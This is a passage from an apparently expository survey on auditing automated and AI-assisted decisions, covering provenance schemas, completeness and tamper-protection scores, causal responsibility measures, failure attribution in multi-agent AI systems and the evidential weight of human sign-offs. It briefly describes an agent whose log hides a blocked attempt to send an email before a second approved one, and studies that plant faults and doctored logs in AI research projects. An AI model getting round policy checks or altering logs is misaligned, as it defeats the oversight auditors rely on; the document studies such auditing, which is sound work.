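If a language model wrote a memo for the officer, the auditor also needs the prompt, the documents the search program retrieved, and the memo itself, because running the model again may produce a different memo.

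These items also have to be linked. The scoring service, the software that applies the lending rules and the officer's case system probably keep separate logs. In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026) calls this the fragmented trace problem. Solozobov counts more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and finds none that covers the model, the rules, the connections between systems and the human oversight in one record. If the auditor finds a model version in one log and the refusal in another, she still has to show that they belong to the same decision.

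### PROV and the Decision Event Schema

PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, is a common vocabulary for describing where something came from. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a number. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities, and an agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. Named relations connect them, and they point backwards in time:

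- The 31% estimate *was generated by* the scoring run.
- The scoring run *used* the application file and a particular version of the model.
- The refusal letter *was derived from* the estimate and *was attributed to* the loan officer.

An auditor can start from the letter and follow these relations back to the payslip. But PROV mostly defines how to record relations and leaves open which ones to record, so a graph containing only the letter and the officer would be valid. Solozobov points out that PROV also has no specific way to record why someone acted, and that the graph doesn't include the model's internal reasoning. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) finds the same weakness in provenance tools for science, which mainly capture what ran. It proposes also recording who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected each action, and on what evidence.

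Solozobov's Decision Event Schema is a template for one record per decision. It has six groups of fields:

| Field group | What it holds | Example from the loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | Inputs, with their sources and versions | Income figure from the March payslip |
| Decision logic | The model or rules, and the output | Model version, 31%, refuse |
| Decision boundary | Other systems that supplied or received results | Credit agency's scoring service |
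| Decision quality indicators | Confidence, data quality, level of risk | Oldest input is three months old |
| Human override record | Whether a person intervened, who and why | The officer's action |
| Temporal metadata | Time, sequence number, protection against tampering | 14:02, record 88,214 |

The schema requires only ten fields in every record. These include the decision's identifier, type, output and time, but not the inputs or the model version. It requires so few because the lightest of its three tiers of detail is for decisions too frequent or too minor to document in full. If a bank put its loan refusals in that tier, its records would be valid, but nobody could use them to reconstruct a refusal.

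Even in the fullest tier, the schema by default replaces personal data with a hash, a short code calculated from the data. The auditor can use the hash to confirm that a payslip is the one the model read, but she can't recover the income figure from the hash, so the bank has to store the payslip separately.

The rules on human action have a gap too. When someone overrides the system, the record must include that person's identity and reason. But an officer who confirms a refusal arguably hasn't overridden anything, in which case the schema doesn't require her name. The template does list "approval" as a type of override, and it has a field for the time between the system's output and the human response, which would distinguish a twenty-minute review from a two-second one. A careful bank would use both, but they are optional under the schema.

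### The share of unbroken chains

The simplest score counts the cases that an auditor could trace from end to end. Sehgal and Bhatti (2026), in *Auditable Climate Risk Intelligence from Fragmented ESG Data*, call it audit trace completeness:

audit trace completeness = flagged cases with an unbroken chain / all flagged cases

The system looks for anomalies in companies' environmental reports. The chain of stored records for a case is unbroken if it contains four consistent stages: the source of the data, its transformation, the detection of the anomaly and its escalation for review. A case scores zero if any stage is missing.

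In Sehgal and Bhatti's test on about 68,000 synthetic records, 94.7% of flagged anomalies had a complete chain. The figure fell to 61.2% when they switched off replay, the component that reruns the recorded workflow. This shows that replay helps produce complete chains within their system, but not how the system compares with other ways of keeping records.

Without replay, the average chain in the study had 2.4 of its four stages, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 61.2% for chains that had all four. Those complete chains alone would bring the average to 2.45, so practically every broken chain must have had no stages. That would be strange for cases the system had flagged, since detection is one of the stages.

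Another problem is that the score covers only flagged cases, so poor documentation of a missed anomaly can't lower it. The best detector in the study missed about a quarter of the anomalies. Similarly, a bank that calculated completeness only for refusals would not measure how well it documented loans it approved but should have refused.

Chains can also be complete because the software creates every link automatically. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) reports 100% provenance completeness across 1,445 automated machine-learning trials, each with identifiers for the proposal, code change, run, result and decision. Some failed trials never produced a code change or a result, but their chains still counted as complete because the identifiers existed. That is harmless if the trial stopped early, but a bank's auditor would want to know whether a file is empty because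 nothing happened or because someone deleted its contents.

### Scoring one decision element by element

Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, gives partial credit. The paper is about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, but the formula suits any decision. For each property that an auditor might want to reconstruct, such as who authorised an action, it sets a list of required elements and calculates:

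property score = required elements present and tied to this decision / all required elements

"Tied" means that the record carries identifiers linking the element to this decision and not merely to the same system or the same day. Suppose the auditor requires five elements for the loan refusal:

| Required element | Stored? | Tied to this refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Application data | Yes | Yes, by application number |
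| Model version | No | No |
| Approval limit | Yes | No, the settings file has no date |
| System's output | Yes | Yes, by application number |
| Officer's action | Yes | Yes, by application number |

The bank has stored four of the five elements, but only three can be shown to belong to this case, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6. An all-or-nothing score would be 0. A program that only checked whether the elements existed somewhere would report 0.8.

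The auditor can't rerun the case without the model version, so 0 is the more accurate score for that purpose. If she only wants to know whether an officer confirmed the refusal, the trail is good enough and 0 is much too low. The two kinds of score also give different averages over many cases. If each of the five elements is missing from 5% of files, independently of the others, the average proportional score is 95%, but only 77% of files are complete.

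Solozobov proposes choosing the properties that a particular claim depends on, scoring each one, and reporting the lowest score, because a mean can be high even when one of those properties scores zero. The scoring program released with the paper, however, rates twelve fields as present, partial or missing and averages the ratings.

Four sample records received averages of 0.458, 0.458, 0.667 and 0.833. Solozobov had built the highest-scoring one by hand. Two of the twelve fields get credit for information that comes from the operator or the scoring program rather than the record. Without those two fields, one of the lowest-scoring records, from a coding session, would fall to 0.35. An auditor needs the list of gaps more than the average, because the two records that tied at 0.458 had different gaps. The coding session record had nothing to identify who or what had judged the work. The other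 record did, but its log of messages and actions was incomplete.

In an earlier pilot, *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) applied a cruder version of the score to six formats of records produced by commercial agent software, from suppliers including Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Completeness ranged from 42.9% (three of the seven properties) to 85.7% (six of seven), and all six formats had a gap in recording the agent's reasoning. But one person did all the classification, using a single example per format. The examples were demonstration files that came with the scoring software, so the results can't support a ranking of suppliers.

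A per-record score can't detect an action that was never logged. *Auditable Agents* (2026), from a different research group, therefore separately measures the share of relevant actions in the record and the share of required fields that an auditor can recover for each recorded action. It also measures how many phases of the process the record covers. In its example, an agent's log shows an approved email but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a human approved the second attempt. Even if every field about the sent email were correct, the auditor couldn't tell whether it was an ordinary message or an attempt to get around the policy.

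### Reconstructing what a robot did

Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes three measures for robots that make many decisions a second:

- **Evidence traceability** = factors in a decision with a documented link to a sensor reading / all factors in the decision
- **Temporal continuity** = 1 − (time without recorded decisions / total time)
- **Decision reconstructability** = 1 if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the rationale, and 0 otherwise

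In one example, a simulated warehouse robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away. The log recorded the distance and the estimated collision risk. It also recorded that the robot would have slowed down instead of stopping if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. In 500 simulated decisions, the system scored 98.6% for evidence traceability, 99.0% for continuity and 98.1% for reconstructability.

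The last figure is unreliable. Temel also reports that 23 of the 500 records were not fully reconstructable, which gives 95.4%. The results for individual scenarios include 96.6% of 100 decisions, but an all-or-nothing count of 100 decisions can only give a whole percentage. The comparison with explanation methods such as SHAP is even weaker evidence, because Temel didn't run those methods and estimated their evidence traceability scores of 30–35% from their design.

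The more general problem is that Temel calculates all three measures from the log itself. If a factor influenced the decision but the system never logged it, it is missing from both the numerator and denominator of the traceability fraction. A loan system that used the postcode but logged only debt and credit history could score 100%. Temel's third measure checks only that a rationale exists, not that it is true or informative, so "Internal policy" would pass.

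### Mistaking a log for evidence

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how often organisations cannot account for a decision despite having a log, which they often treat as proof that they can. It is named after the *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026), which grades evidence on five levels, from ad hoc to continuously attested.

The benchmark has 64 synthetic cases, one for each combination of eight kinds of record and eight conditions. The kinds of record include PROV graphs, signed delegation records and logs from software that blocks forbidden actions. In one condition the record is complete. In the others, Solozobov damages it in a controlled way, for instance by removing the policy that applied or by making the record inconsistent about who acted. The scorer has to decide whether what remains is enough to answer questions about eight properties:

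- who acted
- on whose authority
- what the action was
- which policy applied
- what the decision was based on
- which data and resources it touched
- which versions of the model and its instructions were in use
- how strongly the evidence is verified

A case is sufficient only if every property the question needs is sufficient, which is true of 8 of the 64 cases. The main measure is the overclaim rate, the share of all cases that a check wrongly marks as sufficient.

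| Check | Cases called sufficient | Wrongly called sufficient | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| The record fits a valid schema | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A ledger or signed entry exists | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Four standard types of document exist | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| The record passes its own format's validator | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Solozobov's property-level scorer | 8 | 0 | 0% |

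The first three checks missed every case in which the policy or the delegation of authority was absent. A bank could make the same mistake by relying on a signed log that leaves out the lending limit. The percentages mean little, because they depend on how many damaged cases the benchmark contains. If half the cases had been complete and the damaged ones had kept the same mix, the first check would have overclaimed on 43% of cases instead of 75%.

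The benchmark's detailed results are less favourable to property-level scoring than its headline result. Two of the simple checks matched Solozobov's scorer on whole cases. Unlike them, the scorer also judges each property, but only 288 of its 512 judgements (56.25%) were right. Each judgement is either "sufficient" or "insufficient", so random guessing would get about half of them right. On who acted, the scorer was right in 48 of 64 cases, the same as a program that always answered "sufficient". On what the action was, it was right in only 16. Its perfect record on overclaiming is partly due to its answering "insufficient" by default.

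Solozobov reports perfect agreement between two rounds of labelling, but both rounds apply the same fixed rules to the same synthetic cases. Solozobov acknowledges that this doesn't show that human auditors would agree with the labels.

### Why rules score highest and agents lowest

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares four kinds of system by how many of the schema's six field groups each one fills without extra logging.

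| Kind of system | Groups filled | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Model combined with rules | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Model with human review | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |
| Team of AI agents | 0 of 6 | 0.00 |

A rule such as "refuse if repayments exceed 40% of income" states its logic and threshold explicitly, so anyone with the inputs can repeat the decision. It falls short only on the time group, because protecting the sequence of records needs separate software. A trained model's stored weights reproduce its output, but nobody can read its decision boundary from them, and human reviewers intervene at their own discretion. The bank's original system is the combined kind because it compares a model's estimate with a fixed limit. That limit is an explicit threshold, and if the system also had structured rules for escalating cases to a person, it would fit the rating of 0.50.

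The agent systems in the comparison split a task among several language models that delegate to one another and use outside tools. The system may not make its decision at any single moment, each agent keeps its own partial context, and it may be unclear what each agent is authorized to do. Solozobov excludes simpler agents with fixed patterns of delegation, so the zero wouldn't automatically apply to one language model that reads an application and writes a recommendation.

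Solozobov based these scores on reasoning about the architecture and didn't measure any working systems. He assigned a category to each of the 24 combinations. Giving half credit for partly filled groups changes the scores to 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.17. The order stays the same, but a model with human review now scores much closer to written rules.

One of the 24 judgements also conflicts with the earlier paper on the schema. In that paper, Solozobov wrote that ordinary logging can't fill the decision-logic group for neural networks and tree ensembles, because they have no explicit rules to record. The comparison counts that group as filled for trained models, since their weights can reproduce the output. Under the earlier view, a model with human review would score 0 and tie with the agents. The disagreement arises because "reconstruct" can mean either repeating a decision or understanding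 it.

### Repeating a decision and judging it

A technician who reruns the case and gets 31% again has shown that the record matches what the system did. But the rerun would also reproduce any mistake in the inputs, such as an income recorded at half its true value.

Solozobov describes how such mistakes can stay hidden in a complete archive. Suppose a fraud system uses out-of-date account data and gives a payment a risk score of 0.62, when current data would have given 0.85. The payment goes through without review, and its record has every required field, just like the record of a safe payment, so a completeness score cannot tell them apart. The auditor would have to compare the inputs with their original source or wait for the outcome. Refused applicants can complain, but they have no reason to if they never learn that the system used the wrong income figure.

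Most records don't contain enough information to replay a decision. Solozobov lists six preconditions for rerunning an agent's decision under changed conditions, including the exact model version, the full input, the settings that control randomness and the state of the software environment. The released program checks only some of them, and none of the records it scored passed. With a language model, the auditor would again need many runs, since a single different answer would prove nothing.

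A rule-based system allows a stricter check. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sorts genetic variants, which are differences in a person's DNA, to find those that may cause disease. The software applies its rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that matches decides the outcome. In the paper's example, one of 5.6 million variants matches none of the first 13 rules, which include tests for poor data quality and for variants too common to be harmful. The fourteenth rule selects it because of how the person inherited it. The trail records which rule decided the outcome and the result of every test before it.

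Each rule also carries a label for the kind of evidence it uses, and the software can reject an unsuitable kind before the rule is used. A rule labelled as using evidence about one variant fails the check if it actually relies on a statistic about the whole gene. A bank could use the same kind of check to forbid rules that treat a district's average default rate as evidence about one resident. This tests more than whether the bank recorded its evidence, but it covers only the type of evidence and wouldn't detect a wrong income figure. Bouzinier and colleagues present the software as a proof of concept and have not tested it in live clinical use.

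### Completeness and protection against tampering

An auditor also needs to know whether someone changed the records after the event. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each record contains a hash of its own contents and the hash of the record before it. If someone at the bank changes "confirmed, 14:02" to "reviewed, 13:40", the hash of that record no longer matches, and recalculating that hash breaks the link to the next record.

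Someone who controls the entire log could still change a record and recalculate every hash after it without being detected, unless an outside party holds a copy of a later hash. Hashes also preserve a false entry as reliably as a correct one, so an officer who never read the file can leave an unalterable record saying that she did. The chain doesn't ensure that records are complete either, because the bank can seal a record with only ten fields as securely as a full one.

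For these reasons, completeness and integrity need separate scores. *Auditable Agents* rates integrity on its own four-step scale: no protection, a log that only allows additions, a hash chain, and digital signatures. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, likewise reports separately on whether the records can reconstruct a decision and whether they reveal tampering. The Decision Event Schema puts the time and the hash chain in one property group, so a bank with excellent timestamps and no protection against tampering would get partial credit, and its score wouldn't show which of the two was missing.

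A sealed log also makes corrections awkward. If the applicant proves that her recorded income was wrong, the bank shouldn't overwrite it, because the auditor needs to see the figure the model used. The schema therefore adds a linked record with the correction and leaves the original unchanged.

### Whether higher scores help auditors

Every score in this section depends on a list of required elements written by the person proposing the score. The loan trail scored 0.6 on a list of five elements. If the list also included the branch, the currency, the loan amount, the date and the language of the letter, all of which the bank already stores, the trail would score 0.8 with no improvement to the records. Solozobov concedes that the required lists are "asserted, not empirically validated" and proposes a later study in which two people label real records.

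The lists also differ. A log that records the refusal, the alternative of approval and the two reasons on the screen would get the maximum score on Temel's reconstructability measure, even if it left out the model version and the officer's name. Without those, the auditor could not repeat the decision or find out who confirmed it.

One independent researcher, Solozobov, wrote the schema, the element-by-element score, the comparison of software formats, DEMM-Bench and the ratings of architectures. Each builds on the others, so their agreement about which properties matter is not independent confirmation. *Auditable Agents* is separate work that covers similar ground, which is somewhat reassuring about the general approach but doesn't validate Solozobov's particular lists.

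Researchers could validate completeness scores by planting errors in a set of decisions, giving auditors trails with different scores, and checking whether those with higher-scoring trails find more of the errors. No published study appears to have done this. Temel says the robot measures don't establish whether investigators would find the reconstructions useful.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) comes closest to testing whether higher-scoring audit trails are more useful. The researchers planted faults in projects by AI systems that carry out research and write papers. In one type of fault, they changed the code so that a model trained on its own test data, and altered the logs to match. Prompted language models then audited the projects using either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* reports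 that adding the logs and code made auditing substantially more effective. This is good evidence for keeping logs, but it doesn't show that a trail scoring 0.9 is more useful than one scoring 0.6, because the study only compared audits with and without the logs and code.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a complete record is enough to reconstruct a decision. It tested whether AI auditors could find incorrect claims using the records of different research systems. Even the most capable auditor missed some errors, and the paper concludes that success depends on whether the relevant evidence is easy to find and to tell apart from similar material. The completeness formulas don't measure this, so a one-page account of the loan refusal would score the same as ten thousand lines of log containing the same five elements.

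## Tracing an output to the people responsible

The names in a complete audit trail don't by themselves establish who was responsible. A record might show who took part in a decision, whose action made a difference to it, or who had a duty to answer for it, and these can be different people.

Suppose the auditor finds that the applicant's credit report included a debt belonging to someone else with the same name. Without that debt, the model would have estimated her risk at 17% instead of 31%, and the system would have recommended approval. Four parties contributed to the refusal:

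| Party | What it did | Would acting differently have changed the result? | Whom it must answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agency | Supplied the report | Yes, a correct report gives 17% | Anyone whose data it gets wrong |
| Model vendor | Built the model | No, the model worked as designed | The bank, under their contract |
| Bank | Set the 20% limit | Only with a limit of 31% or more | The applicant |
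| Loan officer | Confirmed the refusal | Yes, if she had the power to override it | Her manager |

The agency's mistake caused the refusal, but the bank has to explain it. The auditor can fill in the second column from a log. To fill in the third, the auditor has to rerun the case with the false debt removed. The fourth depends on laws, contracts and job descriptions, which no decision log contains.

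### Degree of responsibility

The simplest test of whether an action made a difference is whether the outcome would have changed without it. This test fails when several causes are each enough to produce the outcome. Suppose a clerk at the bank had also entered half the applicant's real income, and either error would have pushed the estimate above 20%. The bank would still have refused the applicant if only one error had been corrected, so by this test neither the agency's error nor the clerk's made a difference.

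Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here, k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this person's action became decisive. The score is 1 if the action is already decisive (k = 0) and 0 if the action isn't a cause.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, no single voter could have changed the result. Five others would have to switch, making it 6 to 5, before one more switch could reverse it, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the six majority voters is decisive and scores 1. In the loan case, correcting one error makes the other decisive, so the agency's and the clerk's errors each score 1/2.

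The score also depends on how much detail the analyst includes. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If the analyst's model covers only who threw, each child scores 1/2. If it also covers whose rock hit, Billy scores 0 and Suzy scores 1, although Suzy's score falls to 1/2 if the analyst rules out the possibility that Billy's accurate throw would have missed. A bank's records can create the same ambiguity. If its software checks debt first and stops at the first failed check, the clerk's income error had no effect, but the auditor can't know that unless the log records which check ended the process.

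These numbers measure causal contribution, not shares of the blame. They don't add up to 1. The six majority voters' scores total 6, and the eleven unanimous voters' scores total about 1.8. The clerk's score also drops from 1 to 1/2 because the agency made a mistake too. That makes sense for a measure of causation, but using it to assign duties would reward people for working with careless partners.

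Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person could have expected before acting, given what she believed. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10.

Suppose the loan officer thought there was a 2% chance that the file contained an error serious enough to cause a wrongful refusal, and that her confirmation would be decisive if it did. Her degree of blame is then 0.02. But if the bank's procedures required her to compare the credit report with the application, and this would have exposed the false debt, her blame relative to what she should have known is close to 1. The formula doesn't determine which state of knowledge to use. Chockler and Halpern discuss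 a similar case, in which a doctor prescribes a harmful drug and the lawyers would argue over whether to judge him by what he knew or by what he should have known.

Their definitions also leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the person, both of which matter for moral responsibility. A later review, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), considers a refined definition that takes account of what is normal, because this affects what people call a cause. None of these definitions covers legal duty. The bank would owe the applicant an explanation even if its degree of responsibility were 0.

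### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Suppose the bank divides the work among several AI agents. One collects the documents, another calculates what the applicant can afford, and a third writes the recommendation. When the recommendation is wrong, engineers want to find which agent went wrong and at which step, a task researchers call failure attribution. To test an automated method for this, researchers ask people to label the responsible agent and step in logs of failed runs, then count how often the method picks the same ones.

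*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It has 184 failure logs from 127 systems, each labeled with the decisive error, which the paper defines as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step.

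This definition requires a single decisive step, so it can't be applied to a failure that either of two mistakes would have caused on its own. In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead define the target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would have prevented the failure. With two such mistakes, the set contains both, and each would score 1/2 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. The benchmark labels only one step per log, so it can't be used to test this improvement.

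Later methods do much better on the original task, mostly by working out which steps depended on which. In an example from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, another overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the system gave the wrong total at step 19. The method traced the error to step 16, as the human labellers had. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) filters out irrelevant steps before another method looks for the error. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reorganises the log around the points where one agent hands work to another.

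| Best result for each measure on Who&When | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | 69.6% | 46.7% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The differences among the last three mean little, because the studies used different language models. Results also depend on whether the method sees the correct answer to the task, which Luo and colleagues provided. Methods still struggle with long logs. On a benchmark whose logs average 156 steps, no method that Luo and colleagues tested found the exact step more than 23.6% of the time.

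Agent accuracy is easier to score well on than step accuracy. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o read whole logs from the hand-built system in Who&When and named the agent that had failed 59.8% of the time, but the step where it went wrong only 6.9% of the time. Always naming the last step would be right in 12.1% of those logs, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026).

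A method can also score well by labelling every agent as faulty if the measure gives partial credit. In the Aegis benchmark, methods must name all the faulty agents in a conversation. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that labelling every agent as faulty scored 49.2% with partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set counted, it scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

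### Whether the labels are right

Some of the highest scores come from benchmarks with planted errors. Who&When Pro inserts one error into a run, so the step containing the error is known. Deng and colleagues reached 80.3% step accuracy on a sample of its text logs. But Xu and Gao showed that planting an error leaves traces. In the logs of one agent that plays text games, a simple word-based classifier that read each step on its own found the planted error in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. The agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error in all but one run.

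Xu and Gao trained models on these labels. The models scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. Deng and colleagues use general-purpose models without such training, so their score is less suspect. Still, if a single step is enough to reveal an error, finding that error is weak evidence that a method can trace a mistake through a long chain of work.

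Who&When uses labels from three experts instead of planted errors, but the experts found the task hard. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion, so the published labels look more certain than the experts were at first.

For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 logs, and kept the experts' disagreements. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The experts often had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. For example, one might expect a web search first, while another would accept starting with code.

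Labellers agree more on narrower questions. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 between two labellers identifying the earliest decisive step in a coding agent's log, and *CodeTracer* (2026) reports 0.73 for a similar label on a sample of logs. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), two people classifying the source of a failure reached 0.71 for reports from GitHub and 0.79 for cases from the literature. The coding labellers had to choose one step, and coding tasks usually have tests that define failure. Loan decisions are probably closer to the open-ended tasks, because reasonable lenders disagree about how to assess an application.

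In and colleagues argue that earlier studies made language models look bad by accepting only one answer. They ranked steps by how many experts had marked them and compared this with a ranking from repeated runs of a model. The models did far better than chance. Their criticism of exact-step scores is fair, but their ranking measure gives credit for partial matches, so it doesn't show that models are good at finding a decisive error where there is one.

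A more basic problem is that a decisive error is defined by what would have happened after a correction, while most labellers only read what did happen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading alone can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want researchers to restore the system to the moment before the suspected error, change only that part of its history, and let it continue. The labellers in *TrajAudit* did something similar by correcting the step they had chosen and resuming the agent from there.

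A restored system may not behave as it did in the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with each other, but at the higher failure rate they differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 states. An auditor who compared only the copies would have missed this. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving that position fixed the problem. In this case, the differences never changed the final result.

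Even a correct attribution to "the affordability agent, step 16" doesn't identify anyone who is accountable for the decision. The cause might be the vendor's model, the bank's instructions to it or a manager's choice to use it without supervision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating the automated result as a proposal and storing it separately from the final attribution. If the attribution assigns responsibility within an organisation, a named person has to make the final attribution.

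### What a sign-off proves

The loan officer's confirmation shows that someone using her login pressed a button at 14:02. If logins are secure, it also shows that she took part, and the bank's rules may make her answerable for the result. It doesn't show that she thought about the application, even though it looks like the strongest evidence of human responsibility in the file.

The same is true when a reviewer rejects the system's advice. Solozobov notes that an override's value depends on whether it is substantive or ceremonial, which his framework can't determine from the logged data alone. For example, an officer could override one refusal in twenty at random to look independent.

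Review time is limited evidence of whether the officer read a file. If she confirms a twelve-page file two seconds after it opens, she can't have read it in that time, though she may have read it earlier on paper or in another program. A long review is weaker evidence, since she may have left the file open while she was at lunch. Patterns over many cases are more useful. An officer who reads the files should usually take longer over thirty pages than over two, so if her times are the same for both, the bank has reason to investigate.

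Override rates are hard to interpret without knowing which of the system's recommendations were wrong. Suppose it recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are mistakes. An officer who overrides exactly those 50 has an override rate of 5%, but so does an officer who overrides 50 at random and catches only two or three of the mistakes. An officer who never overrides anything has a rate of zero, but so does a careful officer who happened to receive no mistaken recommendations.

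Solozobov proposes monitoring decision times and override rates for changes from their usual level. A sudden drop in both could mean that staff have stopped checking, or that the bank has improved the model and simplified the files. This monitoring is sensible, but it won't trigger a warning if officers have approved everything in two seconds since the system's first day, because two seconds is then the usual level.

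The bank could get better evidence by adding fictitious applications with obvious errors to the queue and counting how many the officers catch. It could also ask officers to record their own view of some files before they see the recommendation, then check whether they ever keep that view when the system disagrees. Requiring a written reason is easier, but staff can paste the same sentence into every file.

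The officer's authority matters as much as her attention. If she can't override a refusal in the software, or if her manager reverses every override, even a careful review doesn't change the outcome, though her name is on the decision. To check this, the auditor needs records of the officer's permissions and of what happened to earlier overrides, which may be in different systems from the loan file.

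### When other organisations hold the evidence

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Jankov and Piernot argue that EU law is getting better at identifying who has the legal duty, but that the organisation with that duty often lacks the evidence it needs. One of their examples is a bank that declines an application because of an AI-assisted credit score. The bank has to answer to the applicant but may not have the evidence to do so.

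A bank's AI-assisted decision may also involve a software supplier, a cloud provider and the developer of the underlying model. Drawing on practice, Jankov and Piernot say that companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, retrieved documents or thresholds that shaped the result. They don't measure how common this is. A supplier may also update a hosted model, so the system the bank tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

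A completeness score can hide how the records are split between organisations. Suppose ten records are needed to reconstruct the refusal, and all ten exist. The bank holds six, its contracts entitle it to two more, and the vendor can decline to release the other two. The trail is 100% complete across all the organisations, but the useful figures for a bank facing a dispute are the 80% it can produce and the 60% it can produce without asking anyone.

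Auditors have the same problem. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model to how the parts of an AI system work together. Only 25.9% discuss the direct involvement of outside vendors. Nearly three-quarters use an internal approach, which the reviewers link to limits on access. In one audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, the company's reliance on outside partners for training data and models limited what both it and its auditors could examine.

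Only four of the 58 documents (6.9%) assess oversight, which Davis and colleagues define as how clearly decision-making authority is established and exercised. Almost two-thirds of the documents describe several roles that share the work of auditing, usually without making clear who leads it or is responsible for the result.

These percentages describe the research literature, not the audits that companies carry out. Almost two-thirds of the documents propose or outline a method instead of applying an existing one, and only 5.2% concern finance. The search ended in November 2024, so it missed later work on teams of AI agents, where evidence is likely to be even more scattered.

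Davis and colleagues point out that limited access isn't inevitable. Under a shared audit programme for medical devices, regulators get full access to the systems they audit, even though manufacturers have trade secrets. A bank without such a programme has to negotiate its own access, and would do best to secure the right to model versions, change records and stored inputs when it signs the contract. A vendor has much less reason to hand them over once a customer has disputed a decision.

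## Human ratings, questionnaires and expert review

An auditor who can't access the model or the vendor's records can still ask people what they think of the explanations. The bank could send a questionnaire with each refusal letter, interview its loan officers, or have an experienced lender review a sample of files. The answers can measure plausibility well, but they are weaker evidence that the reader understood the explanation and hardly any evidence that it is true.

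### Ways of asking

The most common tool is a rating scale. A respondent reads a statement such as "I understand this explanation" and chooses a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In a comparison, she sees two explanations of the same decision and picks the better one. She doesn't have to decide what a 4 means, but the explanation she picks may still be poor.

Other methods collect words instead of numbers. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews 31 studies in which clinicians judged AI explanations, and describes the main techniques. An interview can follow a fixed list of questions or leave the user free to talk. A focus group is a joint discussion among a few users. In a think-aloud study, users say what they are thinking while they work, or recall it afterwards. One such study had 24 intensive-care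 clinicians use a system that recommended treatment for sepsis. Some ignored the recommendations, some relied on them, some considered them alongside their own assessment, and some followed one part and rejected another. An average rating of the system's usefulness would have hidden these differences.

In an expert review, specialists examine each explanation or decision, ideally using a written rubric that lists the criteria and describes what each score requires.

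### Three questionnaires about explanations

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Users can feel this and still be mistaken, as when an applicant wrongly believes that her debts caused the refusal. On the paper's Explanation Satisfaction Scale, users rate eight statements about matters such as detail, completeness and usefulness. A companion Goodness Checklist has yes-or-no questions on similar matters for independent researchers, who judge the explanation without having used the system.

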